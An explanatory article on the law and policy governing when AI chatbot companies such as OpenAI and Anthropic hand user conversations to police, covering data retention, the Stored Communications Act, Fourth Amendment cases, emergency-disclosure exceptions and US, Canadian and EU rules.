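# When AI developers should hand user conversations to law enforcement

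## How a conversation with a chatbot can reach the police

Companies that run AI chatbots store users' conversations on their own servers, and some of those conversations bear on a past or planned crime. Someone then has to decide whether to share them outside the company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced this decision in June 2025, when it banned the account of a user from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, but did not tell the police. The user opened a second account and, on 10 February 2026, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

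TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a case in Palm Beach County, Florida, in which OpenAI contacted the FBI about a ChatGPT user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. After a tip from the FBI, local officers worked out who she was and learned that the man had been messaging her anonymously. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

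In both cases the company decided whether to tell the police. A judge could decide instead, after the police apply, or a legislature could decide in advance by listing what companies must report. Choosing between these arrangements requires knowing something about what information the companies hold and what the law already lets them do with it.

### What the company stores, and for how long

OpenAI collects users' prompts, files, images, audio, video, and data from any outside service they connect, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). Saved chats also include the chatbot's replies, and ChatGPT can keep "saved memories", details about the user that it carries from one conversation to the next. OpenAI also holds the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. It records the device, the times of use and the IP address (the number that identifies an internet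 connection), which it uses to estimate the user's rough location.

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary ChatGPT conversations stay on the account until the user deletes them, even if they are archived. A deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days. Temporary chats never appear in the history but can also remain on those systems for up to 30 days. A file that the user saved separately remains after the chat it came from is deleted.

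Both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, make exceptions to user deletion for safety and legal duties. OpenAI may keep content or accounts that it has banned for breaking its rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if an automated system flags a chat as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the system's safety scores for up to seven. So when users delete their conversations, the ones most likely to interest the police are the least likely to be erased.

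Business customers get different terms. Other firms use Anthropic's API to build Claude into their own products, and by default Anthropic deletes the conversations that pass through the API within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Some customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which Anthropic never stores the text and so has no record of those conversations to disclose.

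A court can also override the deletion schedule. In 2025 the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, obtained an order that made OpenAI keep consumer chats that users had deleted. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the company still holds a limited set of data from April to September 2025 in a separate system under legal hold.

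US police who fear that a conversation will disappear before they can get a warrant can send the company a preservation request, which is simpler. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the company must then keep the records it has for 90 days, and for another 90 if the police renew the request. The police don't receive the records at this stage. If the request arrives two weeks after a user deleted a chat, the company may still have its copy, but after two months an ordinary chat should be gone.

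Preservation requests are easy to make in the US. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, objects that the statute requires neither probable cause nor any factual basis. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that requiring a provider to preserve records in this way was not an unreasonable seizure. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) describes that ruling as raising questions about what limits exist. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar power in Canada, where an officer can demand preservation without going to a judge but must have reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and to think that the data will help the investigation.

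### Content and non-content data

Content data is what a user typed or uploaded and what the chatbot answered. Non-content data is information about the account, such as the name, email address, payment details and login times. US law protects content more strongly. Police can get a subscriber's name, address, session times, network address and means of payment with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's signature. For other account records, they generally need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation. For content, they usually need a search warrant, which a judge signs after finding probable cause.

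Non-content data can be important to an investigation even when police already have some of the conversation. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a 2025 child exploitation case in which federal investigators knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, including one that asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators got a warrant that identified the account by those prompts and replies and ordered OpenAI to supply the user's name, login details and IP addresses.

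Some of the data a chatbot company stores is hard to classify as either the contents of a communication or a technical record. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that the statutory definition of "contents" includes information about the substance or meaning of a communication, which easily covers the chatbot's replies. By the same logic, a saved memory about a user's divorce is content. A safety score marking a chat as violent arguably is too, though it looks like a technical record.

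### Four routes out

Police can compel the company to hand over data with a subpoena, court order or warrant. OpenAI (2026) asks that each demand identify the account, the categories of data and the period it covers, and says it will supply only what the demand specifies. It generally tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids that. Lee explains that the Canadian equivalent is a production order, which a judge or justice can grant if police have reasonable grounds to think that a crime took place and that the records would help prove it. Cross-border treaties can also apply, because ChatGPT's Canadian users deal with a US company. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with OpenAI Ireland, which asks for an order that a judge has authorised under Irish law. Police in other European countries normally have to go through intergovernmental channels to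 get one, although OpenAI Ireland sometimes accepts foreign legal process directly.

Police can make an emergency request without going to court. They tell the company that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and the company may disclose the data or refuse. OpenAI asks the officer to explain why there is no time to get legal process and how the data would prevent the harm. Anthropic generally insists on legal process but makes a similar exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death.

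In a referral, the company notices something in a conversation and reports it to the police without being asked, as OpenAI did in Florida. US law already requires referrals in one area. Companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports on to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026.

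In the remaining route, police seize a phone or laptop and read the chats on it without involving the company. In one vandalism case, the suspect gave officers his passcode and consent, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. A company's disclosure policy, however strict, has no effect on this route.

Chat logs can also reach the police indirectly, through civil lawsuits. The Tumbler Ridge logs came into litigation because the victims' families and the British Columbia government sued OpenAI for negligence. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the logs released with narrow redactions, and the police can read any log that becomes public.

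### The Stored Communications Act

The main US statute, the Stored Communications Act, dates from 1986, when the typical online message was an email. It generally bars companies that offer the public a communication service, or remote storage and processing, from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone. They also generally may not give non-content records to the government, though they may give them to private parties. The exceptions, listed in the text at FindLaw, include legal process, consent, reports of child abuse material, emergencies, and disclosures needed to protect the company's own rights or property.

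The list does not include a general permission to report a customer who seems dangerous. It does let a company give police contents that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime, but a company that scans conversations on purpose would struggle to show that it obtained them inadvertently. If the Act applies to chatbots, a referral about violence therefore usually has to fit the emergency exception, which also covers a response to a police request.

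There is little oversight of these voluntary disclosures. Each year the Attorney General must tell Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received data from under the emergency exception, and summarise the grounds for disclosure of content where the investigation closed without charges. The count includes emergency disclosures to the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, but not those to city police forces.

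Whether the Act covers chatbots is now in dispute. OpenAI relied on it in trying to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, and the judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, which is narrower than finding that it doesn't apply. The question arose in an argument about sealing documents, where the burden was on OpenAI, and a judge in another case could decide differently.

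Pfefferkorn thinks the Act clearly applies. Courts have accepted for more than 20 years that communication between a browser and a website is electronic communication, even though one end is a machine, and they have treated search queries as contents of communications. The government seems to agree, since the warrant in the Sherlock Holmes case cited the Act, although she concedes that the agent may simply have copied a template. A panel of privacy lawyers also thought that the Act probably covers many chatbots, according to Perkins Coie's summary of their discussion.

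The Act protects content held for remote storage and processing only if the provider is not authorised to look at it for any purpose other than storage or processing. OpenAI's privacy policy lets it train models on users' content unless they opt out, and personalise advertisements for people on its cheaper plans. A court could therefore find that this part of the Act does not cover ChatGPT, leaving only the part on communication services.

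If the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbot conversations, no federal law bans a company from volunteering them to the police, and the company does not need to find an exception. The main limit would then be the company's own policy. OpenAI's policy reserves the right to share data with authorities, in compliance with the law, when it determines "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms.

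### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, which ordinarily means that police need a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose some of that protection for information they voluntarily give to others, including companies. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976, and later to records of calls made from a home telephone. Applied without limits, it would leave nearly everything online unprotected, because using an online service means giving data to a company.

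The courts have since cut it back. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Warshak* that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails that a provider stores for them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required a warrant for 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, reasoning that nobody really chooses to share such data. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court held by six votes to three that police carry out a search when they obtain phone location data through a geofence warrant, a demand for the phones that were near a given place at a given time. The users had opted in to Google's location history, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone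 users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

*Chatrie* helps chatbot users, but it concerned location data. Best Lawyers argues that *Warshak* is the closer authority because it dealt with the content of messages. *Warshak* is an imperfect fit, though, because an email provider carries messages between people, while a chatbot company's own system is the recipient. That makes the user look a little more like the bank's customer. But a chat log can easily be more intimate than an inbox. As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have ruled on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories.

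Even a favourable ruling would do little to limit referrals, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and a company that volunteers a conversation is generally not acting for the government. The status of the Stored Communications Act therefore matters a great deal for any rule that lets companies report on their own initiative.

### Four rules

The second and third rules in the table each keep the channels of the rule above and add another. A legal duty to report can apply alongside any of the first three rules.

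| Rule | Who decides | On what standard | Who checks afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only on a court order | A judge, for content data | Probable cause | The trial court, if prosecutors use the conversation as evidence |
| Also in an emergency | The company, after a police request | Good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | No court as a matter of course; Congress gets a yearly count of disclosures to the Justice Department |
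| Also when the company judges a user dangerous | The company, unprompted | Its own threshold; for OpenAI, "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | The police who receive the referral; the yearly count, if it went to the Justice Department as an emergency |
| Whenever a law requires a report | The legislature, in advance; the company applies the law | Whatever the statute lists, such as child sexual abuse material | Whoever enforces the duty |

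## The case for requiring a court order every time

Under the strictest rule, a company hands over a conversation only when a court orders it to, which for content data means a search warrant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that when police want chat logs, the US Constitution "gives only one answer: get a warrant". EFF also wants companies to fight bulk demands in court, publish regular counts of the demands they receive, and tell users about a demand before complying so users can contest it.

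EFF is writing about police demands, but requiring a court order every time would also stop companies from volunteering conversations. Civil-liberties lawyers are less definite about voluntary disclosure. Jennifer Granick, who works on surveillance at the ACLU, expects more litigation over companies' responsibility to report, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

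The preference for a judge is mostly about incentives. An officer wants to solve the case. A company has a reason to report too much if bereaved families are suing it, and too little if it sells itself on privacy. A judge should have no stake in the outcome and has to apply a fixed standard, which Justice Kagan restated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). There must be a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the search narrowly enough that officers can't go rummaging.

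Telling users about a demand for their data matters because a judge normally hears only from the police before signing a warrant, and the user's objections come later, if at all. EFF has collected examples of subpoenas that the Department of Homeland Security sent to online platforms without a judge's approval. ICE, the department's immigration agency, withdrew some of them after users went to court or companies pushed back. According to EFF, such subpoenas usually come to light only when the user gets a notice and challenges the demand, or when a company reports it. The examples therefore don't show what share of the subpoenas were unlawful, but they suggest that secret demands get less scrutiny.

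A guilty user who is notified may run, threaten a witness or wipe a phone. A judge can address this risk by temporarily forbidding the company to tell the user. OpenAI notifies users once such an order expires. It also reserves the right not to notify users in emergencies or when notice would be counterproductive, such as when someone else has taken over the account.

### The law on emails and location records

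Under section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code, police need a warrant for the content of messages that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, Congress let police use a subpoena, or a court order with a lower standard than a warrant, if they notified the customer. For someone who has used ChatGPT for two years, that weaker rule would cover most of their history.

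*Warshak* dealt with this gap for email. Prosecutors accused Steven Warshak, whose company sold the herbal supplement Enzyte, of fraud. The government made his internet provider hand over 27,000 emails without a warrant and without telling him, according to EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010). In *United States v. Warshak*, Judge Boggs (2010) held for the Sixth Circuit that the emails were private and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government take them without a warrant. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but large technology companies adopted it as their policy nationwide.

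In *Carpenter*, the police had a court order under the Act that did not require probable cause. The Supreme Court reasoned that nobody really chooses to share location records, and stressed that they reveal far more than the bank records in the older cases. It limited its holding to seven days or more of records.

In *Chatrie*, the Court removed that limit and found that two hours of location data was enough. Kagan compared Google's location history to a personal journal and said users reasonably regard it, like their emails and documents, as their own even when it sits on a company's server. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, argue that a chat log is the purest example of what she described. Four other justices joined her opinion, but Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result, so five of the nine justices backed the reasoning.

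*Chatrie* applies to chatbots less clearly than advocates suggest. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and the privacy lawyer Katelyn Ringrose read the decision as a two-part test: whether the data are highly sensitive, and whether the user shared them because they wanted the company to see or use them. Chat logs easily pass the first part, but prosecutors could argue that they fail the second, because a ChatGPT user does want OpenAI's system to read the message. The best answer is probably that wanting a reply from software is different from wanting the company's staff to read the exchange. A panel of privacy lawyers warned in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) that users who connect outside plug-ins may have a weaker claim, because more companies can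 then see the data.

Even on the broadest reading, the Constitution does not require a court order every time. Kagan noted in *Chatrie* that police can still search without a warrant when an emergency is compelling enough. A requirement that judges be involved in every disclosure would have to come from a statute or a company promise.

### Writing to a machine

The Act might be that statute if it covers chatbots, a question the California judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation left open. The answer is uncertain because a ChatGPT user writes to a machine, not to another person. Pfefferkorn discusses a paper by two surveillance experts, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who reviewed the legislative history and concluded that a prompt counts as the contents of an electronic communication even when no other person receives it.

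This argument could weaken the Act's limits on referrals. The Act lets a company disclose a message with the consent of either its sender or its recipient. If a prompt is a message to OpenAI, OpenAI could claim to be the recipient and consent to the disclosure itself. Police who wanted to compel disclosure would still need a warrant.

If courts decide that the Act does not apply, users would lose its warrant rule. They would also lose its limits on civil subpoenas to chatbot companies, which Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains. Without those limits, a former spouse's lawyer could more easily seek a user's logs directly from the company. Users' only protection against the police would be the Fourth Amendment. Even if the Act applied, they would depend mainly on the Fourth Amendment in a criminal trial, because the Act has no rule that keeps unlawfully obtained messages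 out of evidence.

### What the companies promise

Until the courts settle these questions, much depends on company policy. OpenAI's policy, effective January 2026, requires a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies, before the company gives content data to US police. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which Pfefferkorn points out is more ambiguous than OpenAI's wording. The FBI did get a warrant when it wanted a suspect's Grok prompts. EFF thinks Anthropic's wording could also be more precise.

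Pfefferkorn values these policies because they set expectations before judges have decided how a 1986 statute applies. But a company can rewrite its policy at any time, and users have little recourse.

A technical change is harder to reverse. Google now keeps location history on users' devices, so it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that nobody else can read them, "even OpenAI". A court order to the company would then produce very little, which is more protection than the court-order rule requires. But OpenAI would still run automated checks and might pass threats to someone's life to a small team of human reviewers. That would presumably require some plain text to leave the device.

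### The first known warrant for ChatGPT data

The warrant in the Sherlock Holmes case is the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Brewster (2025) reported it in the *Forbes* article *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, after a court in Maine unsealed it. Homeland Security investigators had been searching since 2019 for a person who helped run at least 15 dark-web forums with child abuse material and some 300,000 users, according to heise online's *Precedent*.

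Besides the Sherlock Holmes exchange, the suspect had shown the undercover agent a poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." that ChatGPT wrote for him in the style of Donald Trump. The warrant identified the account by these texts and also sought the user's other conversations and payment data. In response, OpenAI provided a spreadsheet.

The investigators did not need it in the end. The suspect had also told the agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. The investigators used such details to identify a 36-year-old who had worked at Ramstein Air Force Base.

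Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly narrow. Investigators had good evidence linking one user to the crime, and hardly anyone else could have entered the same prompt and received the same long replies. But the case suggests that OpenAI can search its records for a piece of text and find the account it came from. If so, it can probably also list everyone who typed a given phrase.

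### When the warrant itself is broad

A reverse warrant names no suspect and instead requires a company to identify people who typed certain words or were in a certain place. Google received its first geofence warrant, the location-based kind, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Demands on chatbot companies could grow in the same way if the companies become known for answering them.

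*Chatrie* shows how far a judge-approved search can spread. Police investigating a bank robbery got a warrant covering every phone within 150 metres of the building, an area that included a church. The officers themselves then chose which phones to follow in more detail, and the resulting data showed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Finally, Google gave them three names. The trial court found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but still allowed the evidence, because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

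State courts disagree about search keywords, the closest precedent for prompts. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Denver police investigating a house fire that killed five people used a warrant to ask Google who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the state constitution protects people's search histories. It added that judges must examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching is a form of expression. As in *Chatrie*, prosecutors could still use the evidence.

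Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, holding that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, according to Fallon's (2026) summary. If that reasoning extended to prompts, the Fourth Amendment would not require a warrant for them. The later *Chatrie* decision makes the reasoning much harder to defend, though it didn't overrule *Kurtz* outright.

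Courts also disagree on whether a reverse warrant can ever be valid. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2024 that a geofence warrant amounted to a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search that the Fourth Amendment prohibits. Laperruque and Ringrose describe three other approaches. A court could require probable cause to think that everyone in the results committed the crime, which would rule out nearly all reverse warrants. It could require only that everyone in the results would be a suspect or a witness, a standard that Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at the *Chatrie* hearing. Or it could judge each warrant on its own facts. The witness standard suits prompts badly, because a person who asked a chatbot about a bank probably didn't see it being robbed, whereas a person nearby at the time may have.

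Companies are sometimes a better check on a warrant than the judge who signs it. In 2023 the Justice Department obtained a warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had cooperated with earlier warrants in the case but fought this one as "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). The dispute stayed secret until 2026, so the people on the list could not object.

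Other kinds of court order can be broader still. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to opposing lawyers in a copyright case, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*. The order was part of civil discovery, which doesn't require probable cause. The standard a judge has to apply protects users much more than the judge's involvement does, so the case for court orders is a case for requiring narrow warrants.

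### A privilege for AI conversations

Sam Altman wants stronger protection than a warrant requirement. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats, he called for something like an "AI privilege" and argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A legal privilege keeps a conversation out of evidence even when the police have a valid warrant. It would also help OpenAI resist civil demands like the one in the copyright case.

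Courts have so far been unreceptive. Bradley Heppner, a former executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to outline his defence after learning he was a target of the investigation, and later gave the results to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read the documents.

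Judge Jed Rakoff gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Third, Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice. Rakoff called this a closer question, and it might have come out differently if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Rakoff also refused to protect the documents as trial preparation, because Heppner had made them on his own initiative. This last point remains contested, since another court protected AI-assisted trial preparation in *Warner v. Gilbarco*.

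Rakoff's second reason, that users who accept a privacy policy cannot expect confidentiality, looks weaker since *Chatrie*. In that case, decided four months after his ruling, the Supreme Court refused to treat using an ordinary phone service as giving up privacy. But the tests for privilege and Fourth Amendment protection are different, so a defendant could have a Fourth Amendment interest in his chats and still have no privilege over them. Courts read privileges narrowly because a privilege hides relevant evidence from everyone, while a warrant requirement only makes the police justify the search first.

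In *United States v. Kim*, another fraud case in Manhattan, Kim challenged a warrant to OpenAI before the company had answered it. His lawyers argued that the chats would expose his communications with them. Lee (2026) reported in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* that the judge told OpenAI to hold off while she considered the motion. She then let the warrant stand without deciding the privilege question, and left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later. He could get even this modest protection only because he knew about the demand.

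The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quoted, makes the best argument against Altman's proposal. Existing privileges protect "a trusting human relationship" with a professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline for breaking them, whereas a chatbot has no licence to lose. One could reply that the privilege exists to benefit the person confiding, who needs candid advice whoever gives it. But a blanket privilege would also cover a user planning a murder, whom OpenAI itself wants to be able to report.

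*AI's privacy tipping point*, an opinion article in *The Hill*, proposes a version of HIPAA, the US medical-privacy law, for chatbots. HIPAA lets hospitals give records to police who have a warrant, so a similar law for chatbots would be much closer to the court-order rule than to a privilege.

### Whether judges are too slow

Supporters of this requirement argue that the wait for a warrant is now short, in response to the traditional objection that someone may die while the police wait. Federal rules let a magistrate judge take an application by telephone or electronically. In *Riley v. California* (2014), which required warrants for searches of arrested people's phones, the Supreme Court noted that judges in one jurisdiction had signed emailed warrants on their iPads in less than 15 minutes. Prosecutors also apply outside office hours. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern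 District of Virginia's *In re Natanson* (2026), one sought an expedited warrant for a reporter's materials on an evening in January 2026.

The 15 minutes covers only the judge's part. An officer also has to write the application, and the company has to check the warrant and find the data. A few hours for the whole process seems realistic for a well-prepared force, which is fast enough for most investigations but not to stop a shooting that is about to start. The delay can be far longer for Canadian police if they have to go through a cross-border treaty.

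Faster judges can't help when the police lack the facts they need to apply for an order, and sometimes only the company has those facts. In the Florida case, OpenAI's call led the police to the woman who was in danger. Under a strict court-order rule, the company would have had to stay silent, and the police would have had no reason to ask a judge for that user's chats.

One possible fix is to let the company take the conversation to a judge under seal and have the judge decide whether the police should see it. That would keep the decision with a court without requiring the police to suspect the user beforehand. Congress would have to create the procedure, and judges would need a new standard, because probable cause concerns evidence of a crime and many alarming conversations don't describe one. The company would also still have to screen its users' chats to find the ones worth bringing.

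## The case for an emergency exception

A kidnapper may kill a hostage within an hour, and someone who has announced an attack may already be on the way to it. Even a fast warrant takes a few hours. The case for an emergency exception is that the police should not have to wait for a warrant when a company holds information that could save someone's life.

An emergency exception will sometimes lead a company to disclose a conversation when nobody was in danger. Officers will then have read private text for no good reason, and they will remember it even if a court orders them to delete it. But if the company insists on a warrant when the danger is genuine, someone may die. Most people would probably accept some needless disclosures to prevent a death. It is harder to decide how many to accept, and who should check afterwards that there really was an emergency.

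Speed is one argument for an emergency exception, and another is that some emergencies involve no crime. If a teenager disappears after discussing suicide with a chatbot, the police may have no grounds for a warrant, however quickly a judge could review the application.

Emergency exceptions also predate chatbots. US police can enter a house without a warrant to help someone in danger inside, and Congress applied similar reasoning to stored messages in 2001.

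### What the Stored Communications Act permits

The Stored Communications Act has an emergency exception for content data, section 2702(b)(8), and a parallel clause for non-content data. The statute's text, published at FindLaw, sets several conditions.

The company must believe "in good faith" that there is an emergency, but it doesn't have to be right. The disclosure is lawful if an officer's false story convinces the company, but not if an employee suspects that the story is false and sends the data anyway. A company that answered every request without anyone reading it would struggle to show that it believed there was an emergency.

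The emergency must involve "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person". "Any person" includes the user, so the exception covers a suicide risk. It doesn't cover fraud, theft or drug dealing, however urgently the police want the data.

The emergency must also require disclosure "without delay". If police learn on Monday that a man plans to attack his neighbour at the end of the month, the danger is serious, but they probably have time to see a judge.

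Finally, the company may disclose only communications "relating to the emergency". A single threat would not justify sending the police two years of a user's unrelated chats. The exception also covers disclosure only to a government body. If the Act covers chatbots, OpenAI could use this exception to tell the FBI about the man in the Florida case, but not to send his chats to the woman he was threatening.

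Congress first wrote the exception into the USA PATRIOT Act, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and loosened it a year later in the Homeland Security Act. The original version, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code (GPO, 2010), required a company to "reasonably" believe there was an emergency involving "immediate" danger. The 2002 version replaced reasonable belief with good faith and dropped "immediate". It also let companies disclose to any federal, state or local government body, rather than only to law enforcement.

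The change from reasonable belief to good faith probably matters most. Under the 2001 wording, a court could ask whether a sensible employee would have believed the officer. Under the current wording, an honest but careless employee seems to be protected from liability. Dropping "immediate" is easier to defend, because finding a bomb set to explode in four days may take all four days. The 2002 version is stricter in one way, because it added a limit to communications relating to the emergency.

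The emergency exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so a company can refuse, ask the officer for more detail, or send less than the officer requested. If the company refuses, police have to go to a judge. Referrals to police, which usually rely on the same clause, are also voluntary.

### What the police have to tell the company

The Act doesn't specify what an officer must show, so the companies decide. OpenAI takes emergency requests through the same online portal as warrants and subpoenas. The officer has to give a name and contact details, describe the emergency, list the categories of records wanted and the period they cover, and explain how the data would avert the emergency and why there is no time for legal process.

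The last of these requirements probably filters out more weak requests than the others. If the police have already arrested the suspect and found the victim, the chats may be excellent evidence, but disclosing them can't prevent any harm, so the police should get a warrant. OpenAI says it will disclose data only if it believes this is necessary to prevent the harm, which is a demanding test if its staff apply it literally.

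OpenAI's list doesn't require a sworn statement, as a warrant application does, or a supervisor's approval, which makes the process easier for an impostor or an exaggerating officer to abuse. It also doesn't require the officer to identify the account, although OpenAI's rules for ordinary legal process do. That makes sense when police have a screenshot of a threat and no name, but it could also give them the equivalent of a reverse warrant without a judge's approval.

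Anthropic's exception for "imminent physical harm or death" applies if providing the information without delay may avert the emergency. "Imminent" is closer to the 2001 wording than to the current law, so Anthropic's policy is stricter than the Act on timing. It is looser on the other points, since the physical harm need not be serious and it is enough that the information "may" help, whereas OpenAI requires it to be necessary. If the Act applies to chatbots, Anthropic must also meet the Act's conditions, and a risk of minor injury would not be enough.

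When police want data from an API or enterprise account, Anthropic generally sends them to the business customer first. During a nighttime kidnapping, that customer may be a small firm with nobody at work.

### The problem with good faith

The obvious objection to the exception is that good faith is a low standard and no judge applies it. The company hears only the officer's account and may have minutes to decide. Its incentives also favour disclosure, because a refusal may make the news if someone dies, while a user whose conversations were disclosed over an invented emergency may never find out. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right not to notify users in emergencies. No court has to review the disclosure afterwards, and the yearly report to Congress has too little detail to make up for that.

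The best reply is that a judge can review the disclosure later. Later review doesn't slow the emergency response, so the need for speed is no reason to oppose it. California has required such a review since 2016 under its Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which binds the state's own government entities, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA)*.

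The version in Justia's *2015 California Code* (2015) gives an agency three days after it obtains emergency data to apply for a warrant or order, or to ask the judge to approve the emergency disclosure. The agency must set out the facts that made the situation an emergency. The court must rule promptly, and if it finds that there was no emergency, it must order the agency to destroy the data.

Within three court days, the agency must also send the person whose data it obtained a notice describing the investigation and the facts behind the emergency, according to the current text at FindLaw. If the police don't yet know who the target is, they send the same information to the state's Department of Justice, according to the Alameda County District Attorney's *Chapter 35*, a guide to search warrants. Officers can ask the judge to delay the notice if they support the request with a sworn statement.

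This is a better check than the federal one, but the judge's review comes after officers have read the chats. A judge who knows that they rescued a hostage will find it hard to say there was no emergency, and one who knows that they found nothing may be too harsh. The judge also reviews only the facts the police had, so the company's decision gets no scrutiny. Still, officers who expect to explain a request to a judge have good reason not to exaggerate the emergency.

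California applies a similar good-faith standard when police search a phone directly. Because no company is involved, the rule depends on the agency's belief. A bill in the California Legislature's 2025–26 session restates the rule.

Section 7 of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), the federal privacy law for businesses, lets a company disclose personal information without consent because of an emergency that threatens someone's "life, health or security". This is broader than the US exception because a threat to health or security is enough. The company can also disclose the information to anyone who needs it, so it could warn the intended victim directly. As a safeguard, the company must inform the user in writing "without delay".

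The Canadian clause requires a company to notify the user without delay, even if the user is dangerous. A company that told the police where a kidnapper was would have to inform the kidnapper in writing. It can probably avoid this by relying on a neighbouring clause, which lets it answer a police request made for law enforcement if the police identify their legal authority to obtain the information. That clause doesn't require notice. The notice rule therefore protects users least when police are involved, and no judge reviews the disclosure either.

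### The European Union puts the judge first

Until recently, police in one EU country who needed data from a company in another could ask the other country's authorities for help, which might take months, or ask the company to cooperate voluntarily. The sample in Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) included 28,608 emergency requests that EU authorities made in 2024.

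Since 18 August 2026, an authority in one EU member state has also been able to send a "European Production Order" straight to a company's office or legal representative in another, under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the e-Evidence Regulation. The company normally has ten days to produce the data, but only eight hours in an emergency, meaning an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, a company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, and Denmark is outside the scheme.

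A judge must approve an order for content data before it is sent, even in an emergency. The crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes terrorism and child abuse offences.

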